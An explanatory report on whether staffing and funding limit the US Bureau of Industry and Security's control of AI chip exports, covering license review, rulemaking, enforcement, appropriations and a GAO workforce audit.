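# Staffing and Funding of US Export Control Agencies as a Limit on Controlling AI Chips and Semiconductor Technology

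## What the export control agencies do

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on dual-use items, which are products, software and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Advanced computer chips are dual-use items because the processors that train commercial artificial intelligence (AI) models can also train military ones. BIS writes the rules for these items, decides who may export them and investigates violations. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, the President must also rely on the Departments of Defense, State and Energy and on the Director of National Intelligence.

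Whether BIS is large enough for this work is a current political question. *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, a 2024 commentary by Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington research institute, contrasts the agency's fewer than 600 employees with the trillions of dollars of economic activity they oversee. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), testimony to Congress by the Under Secretary who heads BIS, describes the agency's enforcement resources as "spread too thin". But controls can also be weak because a president decides to let chips through, managers use their staff badly, or the rules are too broad for any agency to police. Telling these causes apart requires knowing what the staff do.

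### Basic terms and the chip controls

A license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) permits a particular transaction. Under *Part 750*, the BIS regulation on license review, it covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application. BIS often announces in advance how it will approach certain applications. A "presumption of denial" means it will probably refuse, while "case-by-case" review means officials weigh each application on its facts.

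The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people that the US government believes are acting against its security or foreign policy, or may do so. Exporters need a license to supply them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. For about six weeks in autumn 2025, the same restrictions also applied automatically to any company at least half owned by listed companies, until BIS suspended that rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

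In an end-use check, officials verify whether a foreign buyer is genuine and uses the item as declared. They can do this before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a license or after the goods arrive. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* lists 1,840 completed checks in fiscal year 2025, of which only 54 took place before shipment.

The chip controls began on October 7, 2022, when BIS issued rules that Allen, writing for CSIS, described as in effect a ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips. The rules also covered the software and equipment for making such chips, and they applied to all of China, not just its military. In October 2023 BIS changed its technical test for chips, added more chipmaking equipment and extended licensing to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), a law-firm summary. More rules followed in December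 2024 and January 2025. The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and some other cases, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. In January 2026 BIS opened case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. In November 2026 it issued an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency considers public comments, on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centers abroad. The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

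### The parts of BIS

Export Administration writes the rules and decides license applications. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, the unit's engineers and analysts also investigate whether imports threaten national security (the "Section 232" cases behind tariffs on steel, cars and semiconductors), survey the defense industry, help review foreign investments and handle treaty inspections. A new round of tariffs can therefore add work for the same unit that reviews chip exports.

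Export Enforcement looks for violations. Special agents with police powers investigate companies and smugglers, analysts identify suspicious foreign buyers, and export control officers at embassies and consulates carry out most end-use checks. A small office enforces a separate law against joining foreign boycotts.

The newest part of BIS, the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, dates from fiscal year 2022 and deals with foreign technology inside American supply chains rather than exports of American technology. According to Kessler, its main current task is a rule that keeps software and hardware from foreign adversaries out of passenger vehicles. Its posts count towards BIS totals but add nobody to the review of chip exports, so the agency's total overstates the number of people available for export controls.

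### One application, from filing to inspection

An American company that wants to ship servers built around H200 chips to a data center in China must first classify the servers by matching them to an entry on the government's control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case license review only below two technical limits. "Total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, must be under 21,000. Total memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

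The company must also certify that the sale will not delay orders from American buyers or divert factory capacity from chips for American users, and that its shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. It must certify that the Chinese data center screens its customers, and it must list remote users from China and seven other places. An independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. BIS expected this policy to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, compared with the roughly 30,500 it processed in 2025, so any extra burden comes more from the difficulty of the cases than from their number.

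The application then goes to a licensing officer, a BIS employee who is often an engineer. *Part 750* sets a time limit for this review and for every stage after it:

| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First review and referral | BIS licensing officer | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, Energy and State | 30 |
| Ruling on a disagreement | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 |
| Time to appeal | Any agency that disagrees | 5 |
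| Majority vote | Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 |
| Time to appeal | Head of a dissenting agency | 5 |
| Majority vote | Export Administration Review Board | 11 |
| Time to appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting agency | 5 |
| Total | | 90 |

The total matches the overall 90-day limit for BIS to settle an application or refer it to the President. If everyone agrees on an application, it needs only the first two stages. The clock stops for several reasons, including questions to the applicant, qualifying pre-license checks and consultations with other governments, so an exporter can wait longer than 90 days without BIS missing its deadline.

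In the first nine days, the licensing officer checks the classification and the paperwork, and may approve the application, announce an intention to deny it, or refer it. The officer has to understand the chip well enough to catch a wrong specification, judge the reliability of each party, and read any intelligence about them. For the H200 servers, the officer must also assess whether a sale would divert factory capacity, which requires knowledge of the chip industry's order books as well as engineering.

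BIS then refers the case to the reviewing agencies. Defense concentrates on items under national security and regional stability controls, and Energy on nuclear proliferation. State covers all of these subjects and others, including missiles, human rights and sanctions. The H200 policy is part of the regional stability controls, so it mainly concerns Defense and State. Their reviewers need to know what the buyer could do with the servers and who controls or backs the buyer. They also need some knowledge of the law, since a recommendation to deny must cite a basis in statute and regulation.

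If an agency sends no reasoned recommendation within 30 days, BIS may treat it as having no objection. If Defense has too few reviewers, BIS could therefore approve applications that Defense never properly examined, and processing times would still look normal. A test of understaffing therefore can't rely on processing times alone.

Reviewers also need access to the information BIS holds. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that BIS kept relevant information in several classified and unclassified systems. Energy officials told GAO that they did not always know when BIS had a background report on a foreign buyer. Some reviewers had recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process, because BIS shares more information there. Hiring more reviewers would not solve this problem, but more funding might help, since BIS said it was improving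 its systems as resources allowed.

When the agencies disagree about a case, it moves up through the levels shown in the table. The chair of the Operating Committee hears the specialists' arguments and makes a ruling. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can appeal that ruling, and only the head of an agency can appeal further. Officials at these levels need to weigh a commercial or diplomatic interest against a military risk. More licensing officers would give them better case files but would not settle the disagreement.

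BIS then approves the application, denies it or returns it without action. Before denying an application, BIS must send the applicant its reasons, and the applicant has 20 days to respond.

An approval may carry conditions, such as a ban on passing certain technology to China. Whoever writes a condition has to know how the equipment works and whether anyone could detect a breach. Defense officials told GAO that BIS had removed conditions from seven licenses after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and said the conditions repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the transaction. GAO called for consultation and clearer written guidance, which are matters of management.

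Months later, an export control officer may visit the data center. The officer must recognize the servers, confirm that they are where they should be, and judge whether the declared user is real. Counting the servers does not show who is using them over the internet, so the officer also needs the data center's customer records and enough knowledge of corporate ownership to understand them.

If the visit turns up a violation, the case returns to technical staff in Export Administration, because investigators need a formal determination that the item required a license. The technical staff also help agents obtain warrants and serve as expert witnesses. In its 2026 budget request, BIS counted 33 technical staff doing this work for about 150 criminal investigators, and argued that hiring more agents without more technical staff would leave the agents short of support.

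### How a rule comes about

Writing a rule requires a different mix of skills. It starts with identifying a technology that should be controlled. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires a regular interagency process for this, and BIS also consults technical advisory committees and the public. The people involved have to judge which technologies will matter to a foreign military some years ahead and whether other countries already sell them.

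Officials then need to choose a technical threshold. The October 2022 rules relied partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A year later, BIS replaced that measure with "performance density", which relates a chip's processing performance to its area. The agency said it aimed to close loopholes, according to Mondaq. Manufacturers can design chips to fall below a published threshold, so the official choosing one should know which features they could cut while keeping a chip useful for AI.

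Lawyers have to fit the threshold into the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. This is slow, exact work. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) amended eleven parts of the regulations. Even the much shorter H200 rule amended three, and one of its changes was to move the word "or" so that a list would still make sense.

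Other agencies must usually agree to a rule, and difficulty getting their agreement may have little to do with staffing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November 2026 rule on remote access in its *News and Updates* (2026), saying the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), interprets this as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue the rule. BIS had earlier advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, and had backed a bill to let it regulate this, so there were doubts about the rule that more drafting staff would not have resolved.

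The agencies also negotiate with allies, because a control achieves little if a foreign competitor can make the sale. These talks require diplomats who understand the equipment and know what each ally's law permits. BIS acknowledged in its annual report that American and allied controls still differ, particularly on chipmaking equipment and components.

Agencies can publish export control rules quickly because the 2018 act exempts these rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments. The H200 rule took effect on the day it was published. When drafters skip the comment stage, they lose a chance to hear about mistakes before the rule takes effect, so agencies have to rely more on guidance and corrections afterwards.

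Guidance means telling companies how a rule applies to their products. BIS answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before. Yet *BIS Export Controls* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, found that the agency's public engagement had declined amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also found that BIS was engaging less with industry. These findings are consistent with the rise in inquiries, since companies may call and email more when officials publish and explain less.

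Correcting and clarifying rules takes up more of the drafters' time. After the October 2023 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another rule to answer questions from industry, including one about which computers required advance notice. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which tells chip factories how to vet their customers, needed a published correction within a month. In April 2026, BIS (2026) postponed one of the rule's dates. Some of this work is unavoidable because companies will always raise cases that no drafter foresaw. A count of corrections is therefore at best weak evidence of overwork.

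### Four things a shortage could harm

A lack of staff could slow licensing, delay rules, lower their quality, or let violations go undetected. Each effect needs separate evidence, partly because an agency can reduce one by worsening another. For example, moving an engineer from reviewing license applications to writing rules may improve a rule's technical threshold but lengthen the queue for licenses.

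Licensing speed is the easiest to measure and perhaps the easiest to misread, because officials who approve everything are fast. Kessler alleged that before 2025 licenses were "being rubber-stamped". If that is right, short processing times in those years are poor evidence of whether BIS had enough people to examine the applications.

The quality of an export control rule depends on a few specialists in chips and law, and one vacancy among them may matter more than fifty among clerks. How quickly a rule is issued also depends on these specialists, as well as on senior officials, allies and rival agencies. When a rule is two years late, most of the delay may have been spent waiting for a decision.

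Detection relies mainly on agents, analysts and inspectors, and no agency's records show how many violations went undetected. More agents should uncover more cases, but a rise in cases could equally reflect more smuggling or a rule that made more conduct illegal. A fall could mean that deterrence worked or that investigators had no time to look.

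## Budgets and the ways appropriations limit hiring

BIS cannot hire staff until Congress has appropriated the money and the White House has released it. An appropriation is a sum that Congress gives an agency by law, usually for one fiscal year (October 1 to September 30). BIS's appropriation roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 and may nearly double again in 2027. But increases have come late, the White House withheld part of the 2025 budget, and most of the new money is for investigators rather than for the people who review licenses or write rules.

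### From request to recruit

The fiscal 2026 budget shows how long the process can take. The administration asked for $303 million for BIS in May 2025. In July the House Appropriations Committee released a bill with the full amount, as Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported. Three days later the Senate committee approved only $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The two chambers, which have to pass the same text, settled on $235 million. The House took up that compromise on January 8, 2026, 14 weeks into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026).

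After the president signs the appropriations law, the White House Office of Management and Budget releases the money in installments. BIS then has to decide which posts the final sum will cover, advertise them, choose candidates and wait for security clearances. An engineer whom BIS included in its early 2025 plans might well not start work until late 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows for some hiring delay in its budget requests. It counts funded positions, which the budget pays for whether or not anyone fills them. It also counts "full-time equivalents", which measure the work people do over the fiscal year, so someone who starts in April counts as half. For fiscal 2026, BIS requested 226 new enforcement positions and expected 176 full-time equivalents from them. Every recruit starting around December 20 would produce that figure, but the House had not yet taken up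 the final bill by then.

Until Congress passes a full-year appropriations law, agencies usually run on a continuing resolution, which temporarily holds them at roughly the previous year's funding. During that time, BIS can fill existing vacancies, but it has no money for posts that exist only in a pending budget request. A careful manager may leave existing vacancies open too, in case the final law cuts funding.

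If a stopgap runs out or Congress never passes one, the government shuts down, as it did for the first six weeks of fiscal 2026. Recruitment then largely stops, along with other non-urgent work. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State each depend on a different appropriations bill, so a lapse in one could send Defense's license reviewers home while BIS's licensing officers keep working.

A president can also stop agencies from filling positions that are already funded. On January 20, 2025, President Trump froze the hiring of federal civilian employees, with exceptions for purposes such as national security. Budget tables do not show the effect of a freeze because they include funded positions even when they are vacant.

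Most of BIS's money also expires. Of the $235 million for 2026, BIS had to commit $141 million by September 30, 2026, and the other $94 million remains available until spent. If a post funded from the $141 million stays empty from October to March, BIS cannot save those six months of salary to pay the eventual recruit the following year. It can commit the money to something else before the deadline, such as equipment or contractors, or lose it.

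One-year money is also easier for a White House to cancel. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire while Congress is still considering the request. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Rosa DeLauro, the Democrats in line to lead the two appropriations committees from January 2027, regard this as illegal. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the law firm Akin expects them to insist on limits in the next spending laws.

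Congress may not repeat emergency and supplemental funds, so a manager who uses them to hire a permanent engineer may have to find the salary elsewhere a year or two later. Buying software or hiring a contractor is safer, even if a permanent engineer would be more useful.

BIS also can't freely move money between its units. The House Appropriations Committee's report *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) requires 15 days' notice before an agency adds more than $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less, to any program. The same rule applies to cutting a program's money or personnel by 10 percent. Based on the costs in BIS's 2027 request, two extra engineers would cost more than $500,000. The notice rule doesn't give the committee a veto, but an agency that ignored its objections would risk its next budget.

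The committee also set aside $2 million to continue hiring export control officers for Taiwan and Finland, its only direction about BIS staff. Its other directions gave BIS more work without setting aside money for it. BIS was to investigate Chinese-made solar equipment within 180 days, cancel every license to sell to the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and extend controls to everything on a White House list of critical technologies.

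### Growth since 2013

| Fiscal year | Stage | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Enacted | about 94 |
| 2024 | Enacted | 191 |
| 2025 | Enacted | 191 |
| 2025 | Enacted, less the emergency money withheld | 171 |
| 2026 | President's request | 303 |
| 2026 | House committee | 303 |
| 2026 | Senate committee | 211 |
| 2026 | Enacted | 235 |
| 2027 | President's request | 450 |
| 2027 | House committee | 450 |
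| 2027 | Senate committee draft | 414.2 |
| 2027 | Stopgap to December 11, 2026 (yearly rate) | about 235 |

From 2013 to 2024, the appropriation rose by about $97 million, according to GAO. That is an increase of 104 percent in cash terms and 52 percent after inflation. Funded positions rose 45 percent, from 403 to 585. Spending per position grew by only about 5 percent after inflation, so most of the real increase went to additional positions rather than higher spending on each one.

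About 60 percent of the increase came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, the years around the first chip controls. The appropriation then stayed the same in 2024 and 2025, although BIS issued three more rounds of chip rules in those years. Some of the earlier growth paid for the separate supply-chain office, so export controls received only part of it.

These figures exclude the license reviewers at Defense, Energy and State, whose salaries come from their own departments' budgets. A larger BIS appropriation would not by itself add staff to the 30-day review that those departments carry out.

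In fiscal 2024, BIS committed nearly all the money it had. Its commitments of $200.3 million exceeded its appropriation because it also had $10.3 million left from earlier years. It let only about $0.9 million expire and carried $1.1 million forward. If BIS had returned large sums each year, slow recruitment or poor management would be a better explanation for its small staff than a lack of money.

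This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that money was a real limit in 2024, because an agency with unfilled posts can still spend the salary money on contracts before the fiscal year ends in September. BIS recorded 556 full-time equivalents against 585 funded positions that year, so a small part of its staffing budget was available for other uses.

### The withheld $20 million

In the 2024 budget, Congress labeled $20 million of the BIS appropriation an emergency requirement, which means the money does not count toward the legal limits on total spending. The money becomes available only if the president also designates it as an emergency. Congress kept the label when it extended the 2024 budget through fiscal 2025.

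In March 2025 the White House declined to designate some items, including this one, as emergency spending, and its budget office froze the money. Export Compliance Manager (2025), a trade publication, reported that a congressional committee had sent a letter seeking to protect the BIS budget.

The legal dispute was over whether the president could choose among the items. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, joined Murray in arguing that he had to designate all of the emergency money or none of it. The administration treated each item as a separate decision. On its reading, the $20 million had never become available, so BIS was not losing money it had a right to spend.

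BIS's 2026 request does not show whether any of the money arrived later, because its tables compare 2026 with 2024 and leave out 2025. In the same request, BIS asked Congress to delete the emergency wording. Congress did so, and no part of the $235 million for 2026 depends on a presidential designation.

At the 2024 average of about $326,000 per funded position, $20 million would pay for around 61 positions, or a tenth of the agency. BIS also had almost no reserve left. If the money never came, BIS had about $172 million for fiscal 2025, 14 percent less than the $200 million it had committed the year before. The reduction resulted from a White House decision, not a judgment by Congress that BIS needed less, and it came while BIS was taking on new tariff investigations.

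The episode also explains why published figures for the same budget disagree. Export Compliance Daily gave the increase in the House's 2026 bill as $112 million, or 59 percent, which is measured from $191 million, but also mentioned an increase of $132 million, which is measured from $171 million. Likewise, House Appropriations Committee Democrats described the final $235 million as $44 million above the 2025 level, but it was $64 million more than BIS had if the White House withheld the emergency money.

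### What a new position costs

For 2026, BIS asked for $106 million to create 226 enforcement positions, or about $469,000 each. The general federal pay scale topped out below $200,000 in 2025, so more than half of the money must have been for something other than salary.

Some of the rest goes to costs that any employer has, such as pension and health contributions, office space, computers and training. Other costs are specific to enforcement. BIS's appropriation covers police vehicles, rewards for informers, locally hired staff in foreign countries and full medical coverage for the families of employees posted abroad. Of the 226 positions, 193 were for special agents and 18 for export control officers overseas. The overseas officers probably cost much more than the average, but BIS did not publish separate costs.

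An enforcement position costs about one and a half times as much as an engineer's desk job. The 2026 request included $6 million for 19 engineers, or about $316,000 each. For 2027, Kessler asked Congress for $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 each.

These averages are rough because they divide a full year's money by people who would work for only part of the first year, and because some purchases, such as vehicles, don't recur annually. The totals can also include costs unrelated to the new staff. The 2027 request includes $19.8 million for 40 analysts to work on tariff investigations, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a commentary for exporters. That is $495,000 per analyst, more than the average for an agent who needs a gun and a car, so the money presumably also pays for data or contractors.

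In 2026, Congress gave BIS $44 million of the $112 million increase it had requested. At an average of $469,000 per enforcement position, that would pay for about 94 positions if BIS spent it on nothing else.

### Enforcement and licensing

In its 2026 request, BIS sought an increase of $112 million, with $106 million for Export Enforcement and only $6 million for Export Administration, the unit that handles licensing and rules. Even that $6 million was for 19 engineers who would mainly support investigations.

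BIS argued that it needed at least 19 more engineers to keep a similar ratio of technical staff to agents, but 19 appears to be too few by its own numbers. Its 33 technical staff each served an average of between four and five agents. Adding 19 technical staff and 193 agents would have raised that to between six and seven. If agents get priority, a larger enforcement unit could take engineers' time away from license applications.

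For licensing, BIS planned a "leaner organization" that would drop unnecessary license requirements and concentrate on the riskiest transactions. This is a reasonable alternative to hiring. The lack of money for licensing officers was partly the administration's own choice, since it did not ask Congress to fund more posts.

The final 2026 budget followed the same pattern. Kessler put Export Enforcement at $122 million and 299 positions for 2026, up from $86 million and 247 positions in 2024. Enforcement therefore received about $36 million of the $44 million increase in BIS's total budget.

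The 2027 request is larger but has similar priorities:

| Purpose | Added money (millions of dollars) | Added positions |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, officers abroad and support specialists | 151.9 | 313 |
| Staff to develop leads and help prosecute cases | about 27 | 57 |
| Engineers and technical experts | 11.7 | 38 |
| Tariff (Section 232) analysts | 19.8 | 40 |
| Remainder | about 4.5 | none identified |
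| Total | 215 | 448 |

The $27 million and the remainder are the totals minus the published items. The 313 positions in the top row are 290 agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The 40 additional officers abroad must be among the 290 agents, because 290, 23 and 57 already add up to the 370 extra enforcement positions that Kessler requested.

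Enforcement would get about 83 percent of the increase, and the engineers who support it another 5 percent. Mondaq's commentary found no mention in the request of the license backlog or of better guidance for companies, and warned exporters not to expect faster approvals even if Congress grants the whole sum. The warning seems right, although 38 more engineers could take over technical work for investigators that now falls to people who might otherwise review licenses.

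Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Nobody can make that argument for licensing officers, whose best work may be a well-founded refusal, which brings in no money. This may be one reason enforcement does better than licensing in budget requests, though the administration's view that earlier penalties were too weak probably matters more.

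BIS requested a total of $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* reported. Of those positions, 448 would be new, which implies that BIS had about 629 funded positions in 2026. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement* mistakenly described all 1,077 as new.

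Estimates of the enforcement share differ too. Kessler gave it as $301 million, while Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* put it at about $255 million without giving a basis. The lower figure may cover only the spending that federal accounting classes as defense-related. In its 2026 request, BIS listed $192.0 million for the enforcement unit, of which $158.1 million was defense-related. The same proportion of $301 million would be about $248 million, which doesn't quite match $255 million, so this explanation is only a guess. Kessler's figure is the better one to use because it fits the published numbers of positions and the size of the overall increase.

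### The fiscal 2027 negotiations

Both chambers' committees have proposed large increases. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, 2026 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to the committee's summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the bill gives BIS the full $450 million while cutting the Commerce Department as a whole by 8.8 percent.

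The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026), a draft dated November 12, would give BIS $414,189,000, of which $94 million would remain available until spent. The total is $179.2 million more than in 2026, which nearly matches the $179 million increase requested for enforcement. This suggests that the drafters accepted the enforcement request in full and left out the engineers and the tariff analysts. The bill does not divide the money between units, so the only evidence for this is that the two figures nearly match. If the inference is right, BIS would gain 370 people in enforcement but none of the technical staff it wanted to support them.

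The Senate's draft would also reduce the share of the appropriation with no expiry date, from about 40 percent in 2026 to 23 percent, because the whole increase would be one-year money. BIS would then need to hire quickly, which would be difficult because of the timing.

None of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by November 30, two months into the fiscal year, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*. A stopgap that the president signed on September 2 expires on December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expects another stopgap to run until February or March. DeLauro prefers February, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and the White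 House has suggested March 31.

The White House has also asked for exceptions to the stopgap that would let some programs spend above the previous year's level. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) mentioned exceptions for missile defense, submarines, military health and the Artemis moon program, among others. Neither Akin nor CBS News named BIS, but neither printed the full list. An exception would let BIS start hiring for its new posts before the full-year law passes. Otherwise, it has to wait for the end of a dispute that is mostly about the Iran war and defense spending.

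Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could reopen the figures, but their summary of the 2026 law described BIS's mission as critical to national security. The two committees' proposals for 2027 are $36 million apart, compared with $92 million for 2026. A substantial increase therefore looks likely, but its timing is much less certain.

Suppose the stopgap lasts until March 31, halfway through the fiscal year. At the 2026 rate, BIS would have about $117.5 million for those six months. Half of the House's figure is $225 million, so BIS would have $107.5 million less than the House proposed for that period. Compared with the Senate's figure, the shortfall would be about $90 million.

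If Congress then extended the stopgap to September, BIS would lose the whole year's increase. If Congress instead passed the full $450 million in April, BIS would legally get all of it but have only six months to spend the remaining $332.5 million, nearly three times what it spent in the first half. It couldn't use that money to pay agents for the months before it hired them.

The loss of working time would be larger than the loss of money. In its 2026 request, BIS expected each new enforcement position to provide about 78 percent of a year's work in the first year. At that rate, the 370 positions requested for 2027 would provide about 288 person-years if the budget had come on time. If every start date moved back by six months, they would provide only about 103. Even that figure assumes BIS could have all 370 people at work by late June, less than three months after getting the money.

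## Staff numbers, departures and the federal audit of workforce planning

BIS's budget limits how many people it can employ. The most thorough evidence on how many it does employ, and how many it needs, is GAO's June 2025 audit, which covers fiscal years 2013 to 2024. Senator Charles Schumer, the Senate Minority Leader, requested the audit when some members of Congress were questioning whether BIS could keep up with its workload.

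The auditors took position numbers from BIS's annual budget submissions, compared them with the agency's own records and resolved the differences with its officials. They also collected 15 measures of workload and performance, checked some of them against published figures, and interviewed officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They judged BIS's workforce planning by comparing its methods with the federal personnel office's guide.

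GAO's audit is strong evidence of how BIS grew and planned, but weaker evidence that the agency is too small, because GAO did not time anyone's work or estimate how many people BIS should have. The staffing figures also end in September 2024, before the departures of 2025.

### Where the new positions went

| Unit | Funded positions, 2013 | Funded positions, 2024 | Vacant, end of fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
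| Export Administration | 217 | 218 | 14 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | 19 |
| Supply chain office | 0 | 104 | 18 |
| Other management and policy staff | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | 52 |

BIS gained 182 funded positions over the period, but 104 went to the Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, a supply chain office that does not handle exports. Export Enforcement gained 76 positions and Export Administration gained one.

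Export Administration's total stayed nearly flat, but it had trouble filling its positions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Congress gave BIS $22 million in supplemental funding, which BIS could spend on temporary staff but not on additional permanent positions. BIS created 57 temporary posts and, over the next two years, moved 56 of the temporary hires into vacant permanent positions. Thirty of these were in Export Administration, about one in seven of its positions.

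So BIS had vacant funded positions, and it filled them with people it had recruited under the Ukraine law, which let it skip the normal competitive hiring process. A separate "direct hire" authority let it make the appointments permanent. This suggests that both slow federal hiring and the number of positions Congress funded limited the licensing staff in those years.

By September 2024 the overall vacancy rate was 9 percent, which is not alarming. The rate was 17 percent in the supply chain office, 8 percent in Export Enforcement and 6 percent in Export Administration. GAO described the vacancies as evenly spread, which is true of the number in each office but not of the rates.

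Subtracting the vacancies leaves 533 people on staff. That is consistent with the 556 full-time equivalents in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) if staff numbers fell during the year.

### Work per position

GAO also obtained figures for the work BIS did in fiscal 2013 and 2023:

| Task | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
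| Decisions on whether a transaction needed a license | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| Requests to classify an item | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
| Reviews of which agency controls an item | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Preventive enforcement actions and cases leading to charges | 1,403 | 1,846 | +32% |

The number of license applications per funded position at Export Administration rose by about half, from about 114 in 2013 to 174 in 2023. The 2023 figure uses the 218 positions funded in fiscal 2024.

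The ratio is crude, mainly because many people in Export Administration don't review licenses. If only half the unit worked on licenses, they would have handled about 350 applications each in 2023. The trend in the ratio is more useful than its level only if the share of staff working on licenses stayed about the same.

The unit received fewer requests for classifications and jurisdiction reviews, which should have freed up some engineers' time. Adding these requests to the first two rows gives 156 tasks per position in 2013 and 208 in 2023, an increase of a third instead of a half. But this total counts a simple jurisdiction question the same as a disputed chip license, so it is hardly a better measure.

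The mix of applications also changed. In March 2020, BIS took over the licensing of certain firearms from the State Department, so part of the growth was unrelated to chips. A routine rifle sale presumably takes less of an officer's time than a shipment of AI servers. But the chip rules also brought in applications that need more engineering judgment than most of those in 2013.

For Export Enforcement, the same arithmetic gives about six end-use checks per position in both years. This steady ratio does not show that enforcement had enough people, because BIS decides how many checks to carry out, whereas companies determine how many license applications it receives. An agency with half the inspectors it needed could still keep its number of checks per inspector steady.

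Additions to the Entity List also depend on officials' decisions. A November 2026 CBS News article, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, reported that the government had added nobody to the list since October 9, 2025, the first yearlong gap since 2008. A former employee described the halt as "just a complete stop". Measured by additions to the list, the workload had fallen to zero, but the former employee said enforcement officers were still finding suspicious activity.

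### Planning without a staffing model

A workforce plan is an estimate of how many employees an agency will need over the next two or three years and what skills they will need. It begins with a list of the agency's tasks, including how often each comes up and how long it takes.

Suppose a routine license application takes an officer five hours, a difficult one takes twenty, and each officer has 1,500 hours a year for casework. (These numbers are made up.) With 36,000 routine and 2,000 difficult applications, BIS would need about 147 officers. If the difficult applications doubled to 4,000 while the total stayed at 38,000, it would need 167. A manager looking only at the total would miss the need for 20 more officers, which is why the auditors wanted to know how long each task takes.

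BIS last made a workforce plan in June 2016. It covered the frequency and duration of tasks, and recommended how the agency should grow from fiscal 2018 to 2022. GAO searched the budget requests for those years and found no mention of the plan. BIS officials could not say what had happened to it, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

The consulting firm Deloitte gave the supply chain office an estimate of its staffing needs in August 2021, but the work did not cover licensing or enforcement.

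In March 2024, the Commerce Department's policy office produced what BIS called a workload assessment, which identified a need for more enforcement staff and technical experts. BIS told GAO that the assessment's numbers came from a staffing model. GAO asked for the underlying analysis, but the material BIS supplied did not include the model. GAO left the numbers out of its report because BIS considered them highly preliminary.

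BIS officials said they planned only one year at a time because "volatility in the fiscal environment" and a recent focus on supplemental funds discouraged longer forecasts. They also told GAO that spending caps often led BIS to cut its staffing requests substantially before sending them to Congress. If that is right, the requests are a poor guide to how many staff BIS needs, because they partly reflect what officials think they can get.

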